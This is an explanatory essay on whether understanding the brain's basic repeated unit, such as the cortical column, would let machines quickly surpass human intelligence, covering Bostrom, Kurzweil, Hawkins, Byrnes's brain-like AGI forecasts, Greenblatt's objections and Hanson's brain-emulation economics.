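# Would understanding the brain's basic processing unit let machines quickly surpass human intelligence?

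## What the argument claims

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and some neuroscientists think it gets its wide range of abilities by repeating a small number of parts many times. Some forecasters conclude from this that if the brain consists of one repeated part, whoever works out what that part does could write it as software, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and soon have a machine that outthinks people. The argument is part of a wider debate about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman machine intelligence, and how fast it would happen.

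The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He argued that engineers could reach human-level AI by borrowing the brain's learning principles, and that much greater intelligence would follow soon afterwards. He meant this more as a case worth taking seriously than as a forecast, and in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than one half.

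### Neurons, synapses and columns

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It collects input on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a longer fibre (the axon) towards other cells. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and their strength changes with experience. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity and the rules that govern them learning rules.

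The cortex is the folded sheet, a few millimetres thick, that covers the outside of the brain. Most of it is neocortex, which has about six layers of cells and handles much of perception, language and planning. The cerebellum lies below the cortex, at the back of the head, and is best known for helping to coordinate movement. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 16 billion neurons for the cortex and 69 billion for the cerebellum, so the cortex, which most people associate with thinking, holds fewer than one in five of the brain's neurons.

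A cortical column, a vertical group of neurons running through the layers of the cortex, is a favourite candidate for the repeated part. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) describes columns as the brain's smallest functional units, though neuroscientists still dispute that. The Blue Brain project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, set out to reproduce in software a single column of rat cortex, with about 10,000 neurons joined by between 10 million and 100 million synapses. If human columns were the same size, the human cortex would have about 1.6 million of them.

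The often-quoted figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than it seems. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains, a sample so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely found, on five elderly women, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual number, even though the lower count came from Lent's own group.

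Synapses are even harder to count. The figure of about 170 trillion fits the neocortex alone. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 164 trillion there, plus or minus 17 per cent, and BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* gives 150 trillion. For the whole brain, AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, estimates 180 to 320 trillion, while Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This uncertainty weakens the argument little, because Bostrom's own estimates of the computing power a human-level machine needs already span a factor of a thousand.

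### What counts as a basic unit

In this debate, the basic unit is the smallest part of the brain such that anyone who knew how its outputs depend on its inputs could reuse that knowledge to rebuild the whole brain. Candidates range from the synapse to the single neuron to the cortical column. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, lists eleven levels at which one might model a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules.

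A level can supply a usable unit only if modellers can safely ignore most of what happens below it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Computers meet it, so a programmer can reproduce an old machine's behaviour bit by bit without modelling the electric currents in its chips. In a turbulent fluid, the smallest eddies keep altering the large ones, so a coarse model goes wrong. Nobody has shown whether the brain has scale separation or, if it does, at what level. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants favoured levels between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside parts of a cell, all finer than the column.

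Models of the brain at the finest levels of detail rest on well-understood physics but need enormous amounts of data and computing. Models built from larger parts need little computing, but someone has to know what those parts compute. The claim that a unit will be both easy to understand and possible to run with little computing is therefore stronger than it first appears.

### The five premises

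Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The brain reuses one basic unit, or a few.
2. Researchers can understand the unit and write it as software.
3. Whatever they must add to it (wiring, learning rules, experience) is available or cheap.
4. Enough hardware exists to run the units.
5. More units, or faster ones, give more intelligence.

Conclusion: machines pass human level soon after someone understands the unit.

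Premises 1 to 4 together imply a machine of about human ability, and premise 5 takes it beyond human ability. The conclusion says this will happen "soon", which assumes that everything else the machine needs will be ready by the time researchers understand the unit. If they understood the cortical column perfectly but then spent thirty years finding out how the brain wires its columns together, the conclusion would be false even though everything the argument says about the unit was true.

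Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the safety of AI built on brain principles, thinks premise 2 requires far less understanding than people assume. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he distinguishes understanding the brain from understanding it well enough to build something similar. He compares the second, easier task to knowing how to train a ConvNet, a common type of image-recognition network. An engineer can train such a network without being able to explain what each of its connections contributes.

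For premise 3, the broadest, Bostrom listed what a builder would need besides hardware: learning rules, a suitable starting architecture, and a rich supply of sensory input. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could easily provide the input, and that the learning rules would be manageable, perhaps only two or three. He worried more about the architecture, because a newborn's brain already has structure laid down by its genes. If every human ability turned out to depend on its own intricate inborn design, the approach would be much harder than expected and the argument would fail. Bostrom judged this unlikely.

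Bostrom expected hardware powerful enough for human-level AI to arrive in the first quarter of this century. If more computing power exists than the first human-level system needs (a hardware overhang), many copies could run at once, or copies could run faster.

### Copying a brain and building a new one

There are two ways to turn knowledge of the unit into a machine, and they lean on the premises differently.

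A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as the brain does. In the version Sandberg and Bostrom describe, engineers scan a particular brain's structure in detail and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. They need a database of low-level facts about that brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, but they do not need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

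The local rules take the form of a neuron model, a set of equations that give a neuron's output from its inputs and present state. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), explains that these equations contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a given synapse is. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these numbers. Many cells can share the same equations, but the numbers have to come from measurement. Part of that measurement is the connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. Researchers have completed one for the fruit fly, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. Because a connectome does not determine how strongly each cell responds, Zanichelli and colleagues also call for recordings of activity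 in living brains.

A simulation, unlike an emulation, reproduces outward behaviour without its inner causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none.

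Brain-like AI is a new system that uses the brain's learning principles without copying any particular brain. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), Byrnes describes software with algorithmic ingredients similar to the brain's, which can do the intelligent things people do for the same underlying reasons. Programmers would write a great deal of code, loosely comparable to the genome, part of which would define one or more learning algorithms. Those algorithms would then build a large trained model from experience. The code need not contain anything like a spiking neuron.

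Builders on this route can also leave out parts of the brain, which an emulation of a particular person could hardly do. Byrnes points to people born without a cerebellum who hold down jobs and live independently, and to adults who manage with one brain hemisphere. If the cerebellum is dispensable, so are four-fifths of the brain's neurons, and the unit that matters for intelligence need not be the one that accounts for most of the cells.

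Current language models fit neither description. They reproduce some human behaviour, but Schons notes that their architecture is unlike the brain's, so their progress does not by itself show that anyone has found the brain's basic processing unit.

| Premise | Copying a brain | Building brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One unit or a few | Helpful but not essential: many kinds of component will do, if each has an accurate model | Essential: a long list of special designs would defeat the shortcut |
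| 2. The unit as software | Needs to know how the component responds | Needs to know what the unit computes and how it learns |
| 3. Wiring, learning rules, experience | Wiring and memories come from the scan; learning rules need a model | Needs a starting architecture, learning rules and training |
| 4. Hardware | Must carry all the detail that affects behaviour | Can use simpler operations with the same effect |
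| 5. More or faster means more intelligent | Speed and extra copies come first; better thinking needs changes to the copied design | Speed and copies again, with the option of larger systems |

The entry on wiring and memories is based on a copy of one adult. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. A copy of one surgeon would already have the surgeon's training, but a generic human brain might have to gain much of its knowledge from experience after it starts running.

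The routes also overlap in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some functional understanding, at least to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Byrnes, in a discussion under *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, expects that if anyone ever emulates a person, it will be by reverse-engineering the brain. Work on emulation may also advance AI. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, nobody can reach a full emulation without first producing partial ones, and those would give useful methods to people building AI.

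### What "quickly" and "surpass" can mean

The speed of the jump depends on the starting point. Takeoff is measured from the first roughly human-level system, but the jump in the repeated-unit argument is measured from an earlier point, the day someone understands the unit. A forecaster could consistently expect decades of work between that discovery and the first roughly human-level system, followed by a takeoff of a few days.

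Bostrom gave several reasons to expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it. Human-level AIs would help build better AIs, which would help build still better ones, though Bostrom did not estimate how long each round would take. Hardware would also improve, even if the software did not. If speed doubled every 18 months, a system would think eight times as fast after four and a half years. Skills would spread much faster, because a new system could skip training by loading the program or synaptic weights of one that had already mastered a field. "Quickly" may therefore mean anything from the time it takes to copy a file to several years of hardware improvement.

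"Surpass" is even looser, since it could mean thinking faster or thinking better. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the ablest people at nearly everything, including original scientific work, sound judgement and dealing with others. He distinguishes "weak" superintelligence, which has roughly human abilities but runs much faster, from "strong" superintelligence, which thinks better. A copied brain running at a hundred times normal speed would do a year's thinking in under four days, but the original could have had the same ideas, given enough time.

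Machines might also surpass humans through sheer numbers. A million copies of a good engineer could outproduce any firm, but Bostrom does not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, since they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person can. Premise 5 is therefore fairly modest if "more intelligence" means more work per day, but much bolder if it means insight that no human mind could reach.

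Forecasters fall into roughly three camps. The first holds that understanding a repeated unit in the brain would be enough for brain-like AI to pass human level soon afterwards. Bostrom's 1998 paper is close to this camp's founding text, and Byrnes accepts several of its premises. The second bases its case on copying whole minds and on the speed and number of the copies, as the economist Robin Hanson does in *The Age of Em*, a book about a world where emulated brains do the work. The third expects no quick jump, and can cite estimates from people who work on emulation. Schons puts the first human brain emulation in the late 2040s, with a margin of 20 to 50 years, and the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that it was probably a few decades away.

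## The case that one repeated unit is enough

People who think one repeated unit is enough distinguish what a brain has learned from the mechanism that learns it. An adult brain holds a huge amount of detail, such as a language and the layout of a home town, but most of it came from experience, and a machine with the same ability to learn could acquire its own. On this view, a programmer only has to supply the learning mechanism, which is small because the cortex repeats the same unit everywhere. They disagree about how big that unit is and how soon someone will understand it.

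### Bostrom's two or three learning rules

In 1998 Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, could lead to human-level AI. Backpropagation compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the network, adjusting each connection to reduce the error. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training times rose steeply for larger ones. It also required someone to supply the correct output for every example, and nobody has those correct outputs outside a few well-defined tasks.

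Bostrom looked to the brain for a way to learn without being given correct answers. Under the Hebbian rule, a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Bostrom thought this rule might work better in large networks. It did not seem able to explain everything people learn, such as how they store structured facts for years, so he expected the brain to combine it with learning from reward and perhaps with some undiscovered rule. He thought researchers were close to knowing all the rules.

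Bostrom gave two main reasons for doubting that genes fix much of the brain's architecture in advance. One is that patches of cortex can take over each other's functions. When experimenters redirected visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features, which would be odd if genes had built it only for hearing. The other is that humans pulled ahead of other apes fairly quickly, too quickly in Bostrom's view for evolution to have built much detailed content into the extra cortex.

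Whales and dolphins are a problem for this argument because they have bigger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might come down to a few simple parameters, or even to people having an inborn drive, which dolphins lack, to learn about abstract relationships. This reply saves the argument but weakens it, because someone would still have to find that small difference, and a perfect model of the repeated unit might not contain it.

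Going beyond human level would require no further discoveries about the brain. Besides the feedback loop and faster hardware described earlier, Bostrom expected funding to rise, because each further improvement would be worth far more once AI reached human level. Machine achievements would also add up in a way that human ones do not. If one AI had mastered chemistry and another law, engineers might be able to combine the best parts of both, depending on how modular the systems were.

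Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer, even if their understanding was incomplete. He thought another fifteen years was reasonable because computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years before he wrote, and better instruments were on the way.

### How the 1998 expectations turned out

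Computer hardware reached the lower of Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's processing power on schedule. He noted in a 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed it.

Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation, which scaled extremely well. Engineers use it to train today's large language models, which have billions of adjustable connections. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, mostly during 2022. The missing answer key was also less of an obstacle than he feared, because a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and the text contains the right answer.

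The forecast about neuroscience was wrong in the opposite direction. Byrnes accepts much of Bostrom's reasoning, but thirteen years after the 2012 date he wrote that nobody knows how the cortex works. He counted dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do. Researchers have built simulations to support some of these theories, but he dismissed the simulations as toy models with no practical use.

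The two mistakes show how poorly a well-informed person could judge which route was close to success, though they don't show that the brain lacks a small set of learning rules. Machines that can hold a conversation came from the method Bostrom had dismissed, while the brain's rules, which he thought were nearly known, are still unknown. Anyone who says today that the unit is almost understood is repeating a forecast that has already been wrong once.

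### Kurzweil's modules and Hawkins's columns

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil summarised the theory in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* for a Fortune magazine interview, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013). He said the neocortex consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, all running the same algorithm. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and experience arranges the modules in a hierarchy. In reading, for example, modules that respond to pen strokes could feed modules that respond to letters, which feed modules for whole words.

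These figures are rough. Multiplied together they give 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the 16 billion that Zanichelli and colleagues report for the cortex.

Kurzweil's theory implies that machines could surpass human intelligence, because he thinks adding modules adds ability. He argued that our species gained more neocortex as it evolved, and that the extra quantity made language, art and science possible. A person or machine with access to a billion modules, or ten billion, might make a similar leap. Bostrom's example of whales is also a problem for this claim.

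Kurzweil predicted a working artificial brain by 2029, but the theory of modules does little to support that date. He told O'Keefe that he had consistently said 2029, citing exponential progress in hardware and software.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and co-founded the brain-research company Numenta, proposes a much larger unit. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* (2017), a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he described it as a piece of cortex about a millimetre square and 2.5 millimetres deep. He said that anyone who can work out what one such column does has "got most of it figured out". He also called understanding the brain the fastest path to truly intelligent machines. By his count, the column has at least twelve layers of excitatory cells, two routes for incoming signals and an equally complicated set of inhibitory cells,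 and he expected its function to be complex as well.

*A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposes what that function is. Grid cells are neurons, found in a region near the hippocampus, that help an animal keep track of where it is. Each becomes active at many evenly spaced points in a room, so identifying a single place requires combining groups of cells with different spacings. If each group distinguishes 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten groups together distinguish about 20¹⁰, or ten trillion.

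The paper's central guess is that every column in the neocortex has cells of a similar kind, which track where the column's input lies on an object. When a fingertip moves over a coffee cup, for example, the column that receives its signals would use a copy of the movement command to update the finger's location on the cup, and would store what the finger feels there. In time the column would hold a model of the whole cup. Columns for other fingers, or for small patches of the retina, would build their own models in parallel.

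In a podcast that Byrnes summarised in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (2019), Hawkins said the human neocortex has about 150,000 of these columns, which are nearly identical and agree on what they are perceiving through a kind of vote. He extended the theory to abstract ideas, suggesting that a column could map logarithms much as it maps a cup. Byrnes found this part sketchier than the rest. That is a serious gap in a theory of human-level intelligence, because people outdo other mammals in abstract thought more than in recognising objects. *In A Thousand Brains, Jeff Hawkins presents his theory of intelligence*, a South China Morning Post review of his later book, describes his comparison with Alan Turing, who imagined one machine that could perform any computation when others were thinking of machines for single tasks.

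By 2019, Hawkins believed that the hard part was over and that he had the right framework, with details still to fill in. He thought that if AI researchers adopted it, they could build machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years. He expected such machines to become far better than people at subjects like physics and mathematics.

Progress since then has been modest. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) introduced Monty, the first system built on the theory, in which software called a learning module stands in for the column. Its developers called it a simple, first-generation implementation. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) says that even a single column is a powerful computational unit. Hawkins's forecast runs to about 2039, so it has not failed. But five years after he said the hard part was done, his programme was still at its first prototype.

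Byrnes's unit is nearer to Kurzweil's in size. Dividing the cortex's 16 billion neurons by each count shows how far apart the three are.

| | Repeated unit | Number in the cortex | Neurons in each | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Pattern recogniser | 300 million | About 50 (Kurzweil's own figure is 100) | Artificial brain by 2029 |
| Hawkins | Column of one square millimetre | 150,000 | About 107,000 | Human-like machines by about 2039 |
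| Byrnes | Repeating unit with about six layers | 100 million | About 160 | Brain-like superintelligence probably between 2030 and 2050 |

The counts differ by a factor of up to 2,000. The argument can still hold, since only one count has to be right, but the disagreement suggests that nobody has yet identified the unit.

### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

Byrnes makes the most detailed and most extreme recent case. He sets a high bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he says should be able to carry out ambitious projects with no human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He believes that language models will never do this, whatever further training or tools they get, but he doesn't argue for that belief. Readers who reject it can still accept much of what follows.

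If people can do such things and language models cannot, he reasons, brains must use some other algorithm. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks it lies in the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and works with deeper structures such as the thalamus. He thinks it is fairly simple because the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and because little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. His third reason is that people invented both farming and rockets without any change to the brain's design, though neither has much to do with life on the African savannah.

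Byrnes concludes from this that a brain-like AI could work out how to do new jobs by itself, as people do. He points out that the world already contains eight billion copies of roughly one brain design, and nobody has to redesign a person who wants to learn industrial design or operate a new robot. Many AI researchers assume instead that a machine needs a development project for each new job, whether people or other AIs carry it out.

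The small genome limits how long the brain's recipe can be, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a short recipe may still be very hard to discover. One commenter on the essay noted that compressed information looks like noise, so the recipe need not resemble a tidy computer program. Byrnes agreed that nobody will get AGI by reading the genome and said he put more weight on the uniformity of the cortex.

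Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in fields with a lot of money at stake, but they do happen. Travellers carried suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes also cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and says a proof might turn out to be elegant.

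He told those who expect language models to discover the new algorithm themselves that the models would be helpful research tools, like search engines and programming software. Even if the models did discover it, he thinks it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

Some commenters doubted that anything is left to discover. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who had modelled the basal ganglia, thought the cortex and language models do much the same thing, and suspected that the models lack an equivalent of the brain regions beneath the cortex. If they are right, understanding the repeated unit would add little, because engineers already have something like it.

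A third commenter objected to Byrnes's inference, in the essay's first version, that a correct theory of the cortex would yield simulations with all of its abilities. A human brain that grows up without years of care and teaching never learns to do science, so a perfect simulation of an untaught cortex would look like a failure too. Byrnes changed the wording to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into such a simulation. He still expected the upbringing to be easy to arrange, and thought that a virtual world with blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would probably be enough.

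### Training on a gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, would be enough to fully train a machine to think at human level and speed, and then to run it. He estimates that this would take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² operations with GPT-4 as the benchmark.

He bases the number mainly on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. The essay offers only the general point that learning algorithms differ in how much they learn from a given amount of computing. A well-known 2020 study of language models, for instance, found different curves for two kinds of network. This shows that a better algorithm could need less computing, but it gives no reason to expect a thousandfold reduction. One commenter put a human lifetime's worth of brain computing at very roughly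 3 × 10²³ operations, about fifteen times Byrnes's figure, so on that estimate his machine would have to learn with less computing than a person uses.

A fast takeoff would also require quick training. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks on something like ten data-centre chips, though a researcher with a single gaming GPU might need many months. Fitting a twenty-year upbringing into two weeks means learning about 500 times faster. He thinks that is feasible because chips are faster than neurons, many copies could gather experience in parallel, and human childhood is an inefficient way to train.

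Another commenter objected that the machine would not fit in the chip's memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses takes 100 terabytes, and a top gaming GPU holds 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. This would rule out a brain emulation on that chip. The objection is weaker against brain-like AI, which can use any design that learns as well as the brain, but saving memory this way depends on knowing which details the design can drop.

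Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a better objection. He accepted that it might one day be possible to train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, but expected the first working version to be much less efficient. It would need far more hardware, which the data centres built for language models could provide. He argued that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one GPU, someone with a large cluster would have a cruder version that automated much of AI research, so the world would have warning that brain-like AI was coming.

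In reply to a similar point, Byrnes argued that researchers would make the algorithm efficient early, while it was still a toy, because few people would wait for a year-long training run when a few months of engineering could shorten it. The recent history of AI favours Greenblatt, though careful researchers may behave as Byrnes expects. Companies have repeatedly bought more chips to get results before anyone found a way to get them with fewer.

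### Thirty person-years or fewer

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent. He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, as implying millions of person-years for the same gap.

He starts counting when brain-like AI first does something impressive that language models cannot already do, such as making a real contribution to research. Getting that far could take decades, and he agrees that it is most of the work. So he is not claiming that a small team could start today and finish in a few years.

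Byrnes expects the rest to be easy because of how such a system would learn. Language models get most of their power from imitating human writing. This makes them capable quickly, but he argues that it leaves no clear way to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to make such a program as good as a skilled human, but little more to make it much better. He also cites children in Nicaragua who created their own sign language with no grammatical language around them, which he takes to show that brains do more than imitate.

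He sees plenty of room for improvement beyond human level. Engineers could add neurons, run the system faster or make it more interested in ideas than in gossip. They could also copy it and merge what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 existing papers on the brain, which would make sense once they knew the basic algorithm.

Byrnes considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that progress will be smoother. The objection is that more neurons, more speed and more copies could make up for a weak algorithm before machines reach human level, so progress would be gradual. Byrnes answers that gradual progress needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he cannot think of one.

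Greenblatt suggested that early brain-like AI might need a thousand times more computing than a brain to match top human experts, and that closing that gap would take time. He added that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. The essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet getting from the basic idea to current systems took many years of research. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes responded that people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real ones came from language models' dependence on data and computing, which brain-like AI would not share.

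The AlphaZero comparison also supports the case less than it seems to. Greenblatt noted that one version of a sister program, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But Go and chess programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computing. Games are also an easy case, as another commenter pointed out, because a program can easily play millions of them and always gets a clear result, whereas running a company allows neither.

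Another objection draws on evolution, which can only keep changes that are useful when they appear. One commenter argued that the brain's algorithm must therefore consist of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty, each of some use without the later ones. Researchers might find a few, build a moderately capable machine, and then spend years finding the rest. Byrnes replied that a system without the essential pieces would not impress anyone, so the time machines take to surpass human intelligence should not be counted from that point. Another commenter supported Byrnes by comparing the brain's algorithm to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in.

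Whether 30 person-years is believable depends on this dispute, and Byrnes answers only part of it. He addresses missing pieces that would stop a system from doing anything useful. Without other pieces, a system could still do valuable work but would be slow or expensive, and he doesn't show that these are few or easy to find.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes expects the same stretch to take at most two years of calendar time. At the low end, a system might pass both thresholds within a week, during a single training run.

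Most forecasts of so fast a takeoff rely on AI that improves AI. Byrnes explains the difference with a rough formula from Bostrom's later work:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually assume that recalcitrance is high but that AI systems doing AI research will supply enough optimisation power to overcome it. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once someone has the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort will be enough. He argues that a machine able to do excellent AI research would already have the general ability to excel at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was already going to be short.

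The public might therefore have no chance to get used to the new systems. Byrnes doubts anyone would release them before superintelligence arrived, since engineers could always gain more by improving the current version than by turning it into a product. He also thinks tens of thousands of people or groups would have enough hardware to train one. A leading group that kept its algorithm secret could slow down on purpose, but in his view that would give months of extra time at best.

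Greenblatt disagreed, giving about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every better-equipped group. He thought a less extreme sudden advance was more likely, with perhaps a 10 per cent chance of one worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He said that people working on AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

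## The case that copying and speed would do the work

Forecasters who expect emulation to succeed don't need to assume that intelligence has the simple core Byrnes proposes. If engineers can copy a working human brain into a computer, the copy will contain whatever makes people intelligent, even if nobody can identify it. Engineers could then run the copy faster than the original and make as many more as their hardware allows. Hanson has argued since the 1990s that cheap copies would push people out of almost all paid work, even if the emulated minds never became smarter than the people they were copied from.

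### A mind copied without an explanation

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined researchers who can model small parts of the brain but know little about how the whole fits together. Hanson compared copying a brain on that basis to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it uses.

Hanson's argument requires much less of the basic unit than Kurzweil's or Hawkins's does, because none of his units has to explain thought. He told the science journalist Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the project needs cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. He expected all three within roughly a century, and which one comes last will affect how much spare hardware is available for the first emulations.

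Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that explanation comes in degrees, and that engineers have already built working replacements for several organs that exchange signals with the brain. This comparison makes emulation look a little easier than it is. The makers of an artificial ear know what it has to do, so they can tell when it works, but small errors in a model of a brain cell might only show up once billions of the models were running together.

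Hanson thought a good enough model must exist, because physics is local and brains keep working despite small disturbances, but he admitted that it might be hard to find. He also expected some attempts to come close but fail, because a copy that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad.

Engineers can also do less with a copied brain if they don't understand its larger design. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. That order of events now looks doubtful, since language models already do skilled office work and Schons does not expect the first human emulation until the late 2040s.

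### What speed adds

Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, across speeds from about a million times slower than a person to about a million times faster. He expects emulations to typically work at 1,000 times human speed, at which a year of thought would take less than nine hours.

Freethought Blogs' *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012) objected that nobody could just turn up the clock speed on a simulated brain, because its parts depend on each other's timing and signals travel differently along different axons. This would be a serious problem if someone sped up the cells without shortening the delays between them. But a full emulation includes the delays, so if the computer runs every process a thousand times faster, each signal still arrives at the right moment relative to the others.

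The outside world would not speed up, though. An hour-long chemical reaction would seem to last six weeks to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed. Hanson calculates that two such minds would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. A signal's round trip over that distance takes a tenth of a millisecond, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second.

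*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) traces a more dramatic argument about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves emulations running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. But this leaves out the time factories would need to build each new generation of chips, which wouldn't shrink just because the engineers think faster.

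Hanson gives speed a much smaller role. In his book, he calls it a "growth myth" that faster minds would greatly increase economic growth. If running a mind 1,000 times faster costs 1,000 times as much, the same money could run 1,000 minds at normal speed and produce as many hours of thought.

### An economy that manufactures its workers

Copying matters more in Hanson's account, because a copy of a trained mind can start work at once. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough to make its life worth living. If even one good lawyer accepts those terms, more copies will be made until the wages of contract lawyers fall to the lowest that this lawyer will accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of that one lawyer.

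Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what machine workers of any kind would do to growth. Stripped down, his formula for the yearly growth of the economy is:

growth = (a + α·n + γ·c) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth rate of general technology (1 per cent), *n* is the growth rate of the human population (1.5 per cent) and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 per cent, because Hanson assumes prices halve every two years). The Greek letters measure how much each input contributes to output, with α at 0.25 for labour, γ at 0.02 for computers and β at 0.5 for all other capital. With these values the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles in 16 years.

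Once machines can do human jobs, the supply of labour no longer depends on births. Labour gets cheaper along with computers, so α drops to zero and γ rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles in 18 months. If people insist on humans for some services, and those jobs keep a weight of 0.05, doubling takes 27 months.

Most of this increase comes from assuming that computer prices keep falling. If they stopped falling after the change, the same formula would again give about 4.3 per cent.

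In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the economy to double much faster, every month or so. He bases this partly on how fast each earlier era grew compared with the one before it and on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. A 3D printer can make about half its own parts in three days. If making the other half took ten times as long, a full copy would take about five weeks.

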